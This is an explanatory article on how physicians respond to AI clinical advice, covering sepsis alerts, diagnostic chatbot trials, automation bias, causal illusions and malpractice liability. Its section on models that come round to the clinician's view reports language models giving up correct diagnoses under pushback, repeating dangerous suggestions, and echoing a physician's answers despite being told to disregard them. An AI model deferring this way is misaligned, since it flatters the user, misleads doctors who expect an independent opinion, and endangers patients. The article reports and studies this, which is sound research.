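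UC San Diego tested a deep-learning model that continuously monitors more than 150 pieces of information about each emergency department patient. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* covers more than 6,000 sepsis patients at two emergency departments. After the hospitals introduced the model, deaths in hospital among sepsis patients fell by 17%, and staff completed the recommended set of treatments 10% more often. The study compared 705 days before the change with 145 days after it. The earlier period began in January 2021 and included major waves of Covid-19, so some of the fall in deaths may have had other causes. Still, the study provides evidence about patients' survival, which few of the AI tools discussed so far have.

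The increase in completed treatments also shows why a hospital might want nurses to follow the protocol even when they have doubts. If early treatment saves lives, some of the patients saved may be ones whose clinicians would have waited without the alert. Those patients could die under a rule that let everyone ignore alerts freely.

Another approach is to build the warning from nurses' own concerns. The CONCERN system uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks in the middle of the night, to estimate whether a patient is deteriorating. Early results reported by Becker's Hospital Review suggested that it gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. A nurse is less likely to disagree with a score based on her own concerns, but the score is less useful as an independent check because it may stay low when she has missed something. A randomised study of nearly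 60,000 patients excluded oncology units, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, so it cannot show how the system would work for patients like Beebe's.

### Who should settle a disputed alert

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 sepsis alerts, and 150 of the patients have sepsis. Nurses doubt 500 of the alerts and are right about 475 of them. If nurses could dismiss alerts on their own, 475 patients would avoid unnecessary treatment, but 25 with sepsis would be treated late. If nurses had to follow the protocol every time, those 25 would be treated promptly, but the other 475 would be treated unnecessarily. Asking a physician to examine all 500 patients could spare most of the 475 and still catch most of the 25. This would depend on a physician being able to come quickly, and Hart's patient was lucky that one was within earshot.

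The hospital could also set different rules for different steps in the protocol. A blood test like the one Beebe carried out poses little risk, and its result helps settle the disagreement. Two litres of fluid are hard to remove from a patient whose kidneys don't work. Nurses could therefore draw blood after every alert but, when they have a specific objection, such as that the patient is on dialysis, hold the fluids until a physician has seen the patient. Some patients with sepsis would wait a little longer for fluids. Nobody seems to have tested whether the delay would do less harm than the unnecessary fluids it prevented.

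## Wrong diagnoses suggested by language models

The sepsis alerts that Hart and Beebe disagreed with offered no argument. A doctor can type a whole case into a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and get back a diagnosis with a written argument for it based on the patient's symptoms and test results.

The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes a vignette from an American trial. A 76-year-old man had a balloon angioplasty to widen an artery of the heart, followed by 48 hours of heparin, an anticoagulant. A few days later he developed severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked, and felt feverish and tired. Blood tests showed a new anaemia and a build-up of waste that the kidneys normally remove. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which shards of cholesterol break off the wall of an artery and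 lodge in smaller vessels, here in the legs and kidneys.

Suppose a chatbot suggested bleeding behind the abdomen instead. It could point out that the man had just taken heparin, that his back hurts, that he is newly anaemic, and that blood loss can impair the kidneys. All of that would be true, but the argument leaves out his calf pain on walking, which bleeding would not normally cause. A doctor who saw only the word "bleeding" would have to check the notes to see whether it fitted, but the chatbot's explanation makes it seem that this check has already been done.

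Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Written reasoning also gives the doctor something to check. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote that a patient had a fever, and the physician using it objected that the vignette didn't say so. The model then corrected its answer, writing that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The details match the case of the man with the cholesterol embolism. If the model had returned only a diagnosis and a percentage, nobody could have seen that the diagnosis rested partly on a fever he didn't have. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show how many similar errors went unnoticed.

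### A wrong plan most of the doctors had already chosen

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a case in which physicians might be tempted to choose the wrong plan rather than the wrong diagnosis. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient in their late sixties who had come to a clinic with chest pain. After a walk that morning, the patient had felt unusually tired and a little short of breath. These symptoms passed within minutes, and the patient climbed the clinic stairs without trouble. The patient was overweight and took drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, and their father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. The ECG showed a subtle change in the T waves, which record the heart's electrical recovery after each beat.

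Only 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a daily baby aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days, and the other 26% chose to see the patient again in a week.

The symptom was new and could have been the start of a heart attack, which takes blood tests over several hours to rule out. A stress test in two or three days is still a believable suggestion. The test records the heart during exercise and is a normal way to look for narrowed arteries in someone whose condition is stable. The timing also sounds prompt, and the patient feels fine.

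The physicians then read a prepared answer from GPT-4 and could change their own answers. Over four questions about the case, their average score rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the question about where to send the patient. GPT-4 had one advantage, because it was given a text summary that stated the ECG change, while the physicians had to spot it on the trace. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the patient's overall risk score would have been "moderate" either way.

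GPT-4 gave consistent answers during the study. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. The physicians did not see that answer, but their first choices indicate how it could have affected their decisions.

| First choice | Physicians (of 50) | If the AI recommends the emergency department | If the AI recommends the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
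| Emergency department (correct) | 6 | Correct answer, with support | Possible harmful switch |
| Stress test in 2–3 days | 31 | Possible helpful switch | False confirmation |
| Return in a week | 13 | Possible helpful switch | Possible move to a less bad wrong answer |

With the wrong advice, at most six physicians could have made a harmful switch. Another 31 would have sent the patient home after receiving advice that seemed to confirm their decision. A low count of harmful switches is therefore not reassuring when most doctors share the AI's mistake.

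### Physicians who answered before and after seeing the AI

Everett and colleagues gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a partner. It analysed the case itself, then compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them.

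Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% for the answers they gave before seeing its output. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for a patient. This doesn't show that AI-first is the safer order. The AI was usually right, so an order that made physicians more likely to adopt its answers would raise their average score, but it would also do more harm in the cases the AI got wrong.

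In the group that answered first, the researchers could compare each physician's decisions before and after. Scores out of four for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%). The rises totalled 102 points and the falls 13. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point, which might mean a vaguer diagnosis or a less useful test rather than a change to the wrong disease.

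That balance is about as favourable as any found in the experiments described so far. But like the old 6 to 11% figures, the 8% is a share of all cases, including the majority in which the AI gave good advice. Nearly all participants (96% and 97% in the two groups) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so confidence would not have helped anyone pick out the 12 cases that got worse.

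In an earlier trial with the same vignettes, physicians who used ordinary GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. They must often have had access to a better answer than the one they gave. Everett's team credits the improvement in its own trial to the redesigned system, but some of it may have come from physicians' practice with chatbots. Only 8% of the physicians in its trial had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

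### Errors inserted on purpose

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues studied how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged and the other half to receive them with errors inserted into three of the six. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

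Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

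These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice the average, or about 28 points on the main score. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

If all 22 physicians in the group finished all six cases, the raw gap of 14.4 points in top-diagnosis accuracy amounts to about 19 extra wrong answers. Of their cases, 66 had inserted errors, so the errors led to an extra wrong diagnosis in roughly three in ten of those. That is not far below the rates at which dermatology physicians and radiologists gave up correct answers, but it comes from comparing two groups, and nobody recorded the physicians' first opinions.

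The grading also required physicians to write down evidence against their diagnoses as well as for them, which teachers of diagnosis often recommend as a way to avoid being misled. This may have helped, but neither it nor the 20 hours of training cancelled the effect of the errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much worse they would have done.

A commentary by Hudes, *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers deliberately steered AI advice towards a harmful choice. They used written cases from neurocritical care, which treats patients with life-threatening brain conditions. Hudes says the steered advice led to many more harmful decisions than sound advice did. This account is second-hand, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The experiment also concerns sabotage more than ordinary error, since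 advice written to mislead may be more persuasive than a model's unintentional mistakes.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have the effect seen in the 2025 trial. If so, the result isn't evidence of automation bias in particular. Physicians who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have followed it just as often.

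The objection is fair for this trial, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial therefore can't show that attributing the errors to ChatGPT made them more persuasive. The best evidence from elsewhere also supports the critics. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice on chest X-rays did as much harm when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI.

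The trial also lacks a group with no advice, which arguably matters more. The physicians in the comparison group had correct recommendations, so the 28-point loss combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from good advice. In Everett's trial, good advice added about 7 to 10 points. If it would have helped Qazi's physicians as much, wrong advice left them around 20 points worse off than no advice. This estimate is very rough because the two trials used different physicians, vignettes and versions of the model, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

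The source of advice still affects how often a hospital's doctors see a wrong answer. A colleague gives an opinion on a few patients a day, while a chatbot can answer a question about every patient in seconds and give reasons for whatever it suggests.

### A traffic light for each answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way of helping physicians judge each answer from a language model. The study had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the advice contained errors in three of the six. Half of the physicians also received two cues. The first told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The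 researchers produced the rating by averaging the scores of three language models from different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Errors in the first trial had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough, because the second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit.

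It isn't clear how the cues helped. A red light could have led physicians to reject wrong recommendations, and a green light could have made them readier to accept correct ones. Both would raise the overall score, but only the first would prevent harmful switches. The physicians also received the lights and the general accuracy figure together, so the trial can't show whether the figure contributed anything.

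The inserted errors may have been unusually easy for the three rating models to catch, because none of those models had made them, and a good model given the case afresh would often produce a different diagnosis. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the cause may be a misleading case, and the other models may then make the same error, so that the light is green for a wrong diagnosis. Pesapane's heat maps had a similar problem, because the researchers had also altered the AI's answer after it was produced.

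Averaging can also hide a warning. If two models rate a recommendation at 90 out of 100 and the third rates it at 15, the average is 65, the same as if all three had given a mildly doubtful 65. In the first case, the low rating may reflect the calf pain that the other two ratings did not account for, and the physician would want to know that. Showing the three ratings separately would reveal the disagreement but make the screen more complicated.

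### Models that come round to the clinician's view

All of these trials treat the AI's advice as independent of the clinician, but in a conversation the clinician also influences the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed this in a sample of 58 cases. When the physician pasted in three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, even though the researchers had told the system to disregard the physician's answers. The figure was 3% when the AI answered first.

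Suppose the doctor with the chest-pain patient writes, "I'm planning a stress test in two days. Anything else to consider?" The model would have recommended the emergency department if it had seen only the case. Because the message includes the plan, it agrees and suggests some blood tests. The doctor believes two independent opinions have matched, and never sees the disagreement that could have helped the patient.

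Lopez and colleagues found that when a simulated clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, language models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, but the drop varied greatly by model. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often. The rate for GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning was the most resistant, and its rate did not fall.

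Giving the models expert reasoning that included the correct diagnosis raised their success by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain does not reflect better diagnosis, because a model can repeat the diagnosis it was given, which adds nothing to what the doctor already knew.

Lopez's team then had a simulated clinician challenge the models' diagnoses, arguing for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right.

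| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changes its diagnosis nearly every time a clinician argues for a different one, whether or not the clinician is right, so the change is almost worthless as evidence. A change by GPT-5 with reasoning is better evidence, because it changed its answer about four times as often when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong. But it also kept nearly three-quarters of its own wrong diagnoses when given a correct argument. A clinician who assumed that GPT-5 must be right because it kept its answer would often give up a correct view.

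The researchers also varied how believable the clinician's wrong diagnosis was. Twenty of the 21 model versions gave way more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to one that the patient's data contradicted or that no expert would list. This comparison seems to be missing for human clinicians. GPT-5 without reasoning yielded more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis (46%) than when the clinician only asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, yielding 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. A doctor therefore can't assume that a habit that works with one chatbot will work with another.

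#### Keeping the second opinion independent

Lopez's team tested a simple remedy by adding a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's message. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored the correct diagnoses that misleading reasoning had pushed off the models' lists, and it kept the benefit of expert reasoning. It was less effective at stopping the models from repeating dangerous next steps. GPT-5 had repeated 47.5% of the clinician's suggestions that could cause severe harm, and with the various changes in wording it still repeated between 39% and 47.5%.

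Another option is to run the same case many times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Over 20 runs, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also discarded about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

The simplest solution is to ask for the AI's view before revealing one's own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that yield easily. A doctor can do this and still follow the advice to form an opinion before seeing the AI's by writing a diagnosis in the patient's notes, giving the chatbot only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two. Everett's trial did not test this arrangement, because the physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the system. They may have received fewer useful disagreements as a result, which could be one reason the AI-first group scored higher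 on the final diagnosis and next steps.

### How often the models are wrong

The harm also depends on how often a chatbot gives wrong advice on its own, which varies with the cases. The AI alone scored 87% on Everett's vignettes. Models released in late 2025 left the correct diagnosis off their lists in roughly a fifth to a third of runs on the harder cases in Lopez's experiment. GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 44% of runs on those cases with minimal reasoning and 58% with a little more. Lopez's cases come from a journal that publishes instructive puzzles, so errors should be less common in an ordinary clinic.

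A Stanford study looked at harm instead of diagnosis. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports severe errors in 22% of cases. It says 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend an important test or treatment. Omissions could be especially hard for a doctor to catch. The physician in Everett's trial could check the false statement about a fever against the notes, but a doctor has to think of a missing test independently, and a long, well-organised answer can give the impression that nothing is missing. According to the same report, two-thirds of American physicians now use language models in their practice, and one in five use them for second opinions on patient care.

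### Trials with real patients

Most randomised trials of these systems have used written vignettes, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. A few studies have followed clinicians treating actual patients, and their results are less uniform.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and it did little better than guessing. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It does suggest that doctors weren't pasting in the chatbot's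 text on a large scale. But a wrong diagnosis accepted in one case out of 50 could harm a patient and would hardly change the notes overall.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a study in African primary care in which reviewers assessed nearly 1,500 individual responses. They judged that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, including 37 that raised major safety concerns. Almost all the responses (99%) agreed with local guidelines, so a response can follow the guidelines and still contain potentially harmful advice.

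The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. In about 4.6% of all encounters, then, what the clinician did at least partly matched harmful advice, though some of these clinicians may have intended to do the same thing anyway. The reviewers judged the potential for harm, not whether patients were harmed.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a trial that randomised groups of clinicians or clinics instead of individual patients. The system raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's record as incorrect or harmful, so every alert was a disagreement with the clinician. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

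Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decisions were unjustified in 716 encounters, which must include at least 289 where they had followed part of the advice. If the panel was right, clinicians in these clinics relied too little on the advice far more often than they deferred to bad advice, and a safeguard that made them warier of the alerts would probably have made their decisions worse.

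The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly, because clinicians can know things about a patient that they never write down, such as that the family cannot afford a test or has already tried a drug. The system and the panel could both have lacked the same unrecorded fact. These totals also don't show how the clinicians responded to the 42 unsafe alerts. The trial found no evidence that the system changed how often patients received antibiotics correctly, but the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55).

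## Physicians who keep trusting an AI after treatment results contradict it

In almost all of the experiments so far, clinicians made a decision and never learned what happened to the patient, though doctors in practice often do find out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) tested whether physicians would lose trust in an AI that kept giving wrong advice as the treatment results came in. In two online experiments with 223 physicians, they generally went on trusting it. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug they were giving had no effect.

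### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The first experiment had 105 physicians and the second 118, after the researchers dropped 18 people who failed attention checks. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. The screen showed only that the patient had the disease and that an AI had classified them as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to the drug, meaning more likely or less likely to improve with it. Thirty patients had each label. The physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient had healed.

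The labels were wrong, because the two groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients healed with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% healed with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The AI repeated its error throughout the series of patients, as the biased chest X-ray models did, so the physicians had many chances to discover it.

After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

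| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised the chance of healing by 50 percentage points, so the label led to about five fewer recoveries in the first group. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients. If the drug had been real, those patients could have suffered side effects or missed a treatment that worked.

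The ratings were almost the same in the two experiments, although the drug worked in only one. In both, 70% of treated patients healed, so the physicians may have judged the drug mainly by how treated patients did, without considering how many would have healed anyway. However, physicians gave the ineffective drug to fewer patients (58%) than the working one (73%). This suggests that the results influenced their decisions somewhat, though the two experiments had different participants.

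Most patients in the second experiment healed, which made the drug look effective. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) wrongly describes the doctors as missing evidence that their patients had not healed.

Physicians answered questions about the AI itself only in the first experiment. They rated the reliability of its classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither this rating nor a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI predicted how differently a physician treated the two groups. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who trusted the AI more to follow its labels more closely. They suggest that people's automatic attitudes may differ from the ones they report. A simpler possibility is that physicians who doubt a label still use it when nothing else on the screen distinguishes one patient from another.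 The radiologists in Gaube's chest X-ray experiment also followed advice labelled as AI, even though they rated it lower.

### The missing comparison group

A doctor can judge a drug only by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not. A label that changes whom the doctor treats also changes how many patients are left for that comparison.

In a hypothetical example, 60% of patients recover from a disease without help, and the drug for it does nothing. An AI labels 50 patients as sensitive to the drug and 50 as not sensitive, but the labels are meaningless. The doctor treats 45 of the patients labelled sensitive and 15 of those labelled not sensitive.

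| AI's label | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 27 of 45 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Not sensitive | 9 of 15 (60%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |

The doctor can remember 27 "sensitive" patients who took the drug and got better, but only nine other patients who did. The label therefore seems right, but the numbers differ only because she treated three times as many "sensitive" patients. The same percentage of patients got better whatever their label and whether or not they took the drug.

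Even a doctor who worked out the percentages could wrongly conclude that the drug helped, because she left only five "sensitive" patients untreated. By chance, two or fewer of those five would recover about a third of the time. The drug would then appear to raise the recovery rate from 40% or less to 60%.

Psychologists call the resulting belief a causal illusion, meaning a belief that one thing causes another when it does not. It tends to be strongest when people use the treatment often and most patients get better with or without it.

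The physicians' results fit this explanation. Those who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it more effective for them, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the "highly sensitive" patients, the correlations were weaker, at 0.15 and 0.23, and the 0.15 could be due to chance. Causation could also run the other way, since a physician who thinks a drug works will give it to more people. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot determine the direction.

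### Earlier experiments with laypeople

The physicians' task came from a long series of experiments on causal illusions. In one, *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, 64 psychology students played doctors and decided, with no labels to guide them, which of 40 patients should get a fictitious medicine called Batatrim. Another, *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, gave people information about recovery rates before they began. It concluded that such prior knowledge can change whom people choose to treat and so produce the illusion.

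Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, added the false sensitivity labels. They gave 99 internet users a working drug to use in the task and 170 psychology students a useless one. The recovery rates were the same as in the later experiments with physicians. The researchers told some participants that their budget was ample and others that it was tight, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients.

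With a tight budget, the internet users mostly kept the working drug for "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as less effective for "barely sensitive" ones. With an ample budget, they treated both groups about equally but still rated the drug as less effective for "barely sensitive" patients, so unequal treatment cannot fully explain the lower ratings. Some of these participants seem to have based their ratings on what the instructions said about the labels, even though their own patients' results gave them no reason to. The students with the useless drug gave it to "non-sensitive" patients less often, whatever their budget, and rated it as less effective for them.

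The labels influenced these participants even though the researchers never told them the labels came from an AI. The physician experiments cannot show whether naming an AI as the source made the labels more persuasive, because every physician received labels from the AI. Without a group that had no labels, they also cannot show how much of the belief in the useless drug was due to the AI. Laypeople overrate useless drugs even without labels, so the AI probably accounts for the gap between the two ratings in the second experiment but not for all of either rating.

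DHInsights reports that the doctors appeared no better than laypeople at spotting the classification errors. The pattern of results was similar, but only the laypeople had to manage budgets, so the experiments don't show which group would do better at the same task.

### What a physician could have learned from 60 patients

The physicians had only limited evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "lowly sensitive" ones, and about 70% of each group healed. With so few patients, the difference between the two healing rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points in either direction. Accounting for untreated patients as well would make the comparison even less precise, because the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

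A physician who began by believing the AI could therefore see equal recovery rates and still reasonably suspect a modest difference. The average gap between the two ratings was 18.5 points, well within that margin. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a good reason not to, and these physicians had no information about whether anyone had tested the AI. The researchers think most probably assumed that someone had.

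The shares in the table are also averages over all 60 patients, including the first few, when the physicians had no results to learn from and it was reasonable to treat the two groups differently. The final ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn, because the physicians gave them after seeing every result.

The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The margin of error is about 23 points, so the results could not support a rating of 68 for one group or 47 for the other.

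Part of that error may come from the rating scale. Nobody could choose a number below zero, so any guessing raised the average, and an unsure physician may have chosen 50. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes this criticism of such experiments in general. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), Vinas, Blanco and Matute agree that ratings are lower on a scale from −100 to 100, but respond that such a scale may draw people towards zero and understate the illusion.

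The first experiment has a different problem, because 50 was not the only defensible answer. Without the drug, 80% of patients would have stayed ill, and the drug healed five in eight of those patients. A physician who took that share as the drug's effectiveness would have answered 62 or 63. Neither problem explains why the physicians gave the two groups different ratings, since they used the same scale for both.

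### How the task differed from a clinic

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and relied on their word that they were doctors. They reported an average of 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second, and general medicine was the most common specialty. Physicians with research training might be quicker to test a classification against their own results, but the paper doesn't compare specialties.

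Because the disease was fictitious, the physicians also lacked most of what they would normally use to question an AI. They had no medical history, test results or knowledge of how the drug was supposed to work, and they couldn't ask a colleague or look for a published trial. A doctor with those resources might well have discovered that the drug was useless, although a newly installed classification system may have little published evidence to check.

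Real drugs also have side effects, but participants in these experiments weren't told about any. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, people gave a useless medicine less often and overrated it less when they knew it had side effects. Doctors who are cautious with a risky drug may therefore end up with a better comparison group of untreated patients.

The physicians also had nothing to lose by being wrong. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas's group tested whether money would help laypeople judge a useless drug, offering up to £2 for an accurate rating. The money did not reduce the illusion, whether participants heard about it before treating their patients or only afterwards. Explaining how to work out whether one thing causes another did reduce it, in the conditions that usually make the illusion strong. This suggests that the illusion comes more from not knowing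 what to compare than from a lack of effort, but £2 is a much weaker incentive than responsibility for a patient or the threat of a lawsuit.

In other ways the experiment was easier than practice. The physicians learned at once whether each patient had healed, including those they had not treated. In a clinic, results can take months to appear, and patients who recover may never come back to report it. Doctors also have medical reasons for choosing whom to treat, so their untreated patients may have been healthier or sicker from the start, which can make a simple comparison of recovery rates misleading.

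The false ECG readings described earlier could create the same illusion. If a patient takes an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation they do not have and goes years without a stroke, the treatment looks successful to the doctor. Rereading the ECG would reveal the error, but nobody has a reason to reread it while the patient stays well.

### Getting a fair comparison

Aranzazu Viñas, the lead researcher, recommends critical-thinking training in her interview with DHInsights and says it has reduced causal illusions. Such training usually teaches people to look at untreated cases as well as treated ones. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, which tested training with high-school students, notes that people tend to treat most patients by default. It suggests that treating closer to half of them may be important for judging a drug accurately.

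A doctor can't withhold a promising drug from half of her patients just to find out whether it works. This is partly why randomised trials exist, and they make the comparison fair by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. To test an AI's sensitivity labels, researchers would randomise patients within each label and check whether the drug's benefit differed between the labels. A trial that enrolled only "sensitive" patients could show that the drug worked for them, but not that the label had identified the right people.

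Where no such trial exists, a hospital could at least combine its doctors' records. If 40 doctors had each left five "sensitive" patients untreated, the hospital would have 200 untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Chance would matter much less, but the doctors' reasons for not treating those patients could still distort the result.

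## What clinicians risk by following or rejecting the AI

On a real ward, a clinician who disagrees with an AI has to consider the legal risk as well as the patient, because either following or rejecting the advice could end in a malpractice claim. The physicians in these experiments did not face this risk.

### The standard of care

To win a malpractice suit in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. It applies to conduct, so a doctor who took proper care but still got the diagnosis wrong has not been negligent. At trial, expert witnesses usually describe the standard and a jury decides whether the clinician met it.

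An AI's advice does not set this standard. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, an opinion piece about malpractice insurance, warns that clinicians who follow the advice don't automatically meet the standard and are liable for any AI mistake they sign off on. But the advice is part of the circumstances, and a competent radiologist would presumably look again at a scan that software had flagged.

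The doctor who sent the breathless woman home with antibiotics would face an awkward question in court about why he did not order the scan he had been about to order. If he had instead rejected the software's advice and treated her for a clot, but she turned out to have pneumonia and it got worse, her lawyer could show the jury that the software had given the correct diagnosis.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most American states the health care provider is the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

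### Radiologists who overrule a correct flag

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how people judge a radiologist who overruled an AI that was right. In their hypothetical lawsuit, the radiologist misses a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. In the team's earlier experiment, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 78.7% of the time in a similar case where the AI had flagged a missed lung cancer. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had also found nothing, although the radiologist's mistake was the same.

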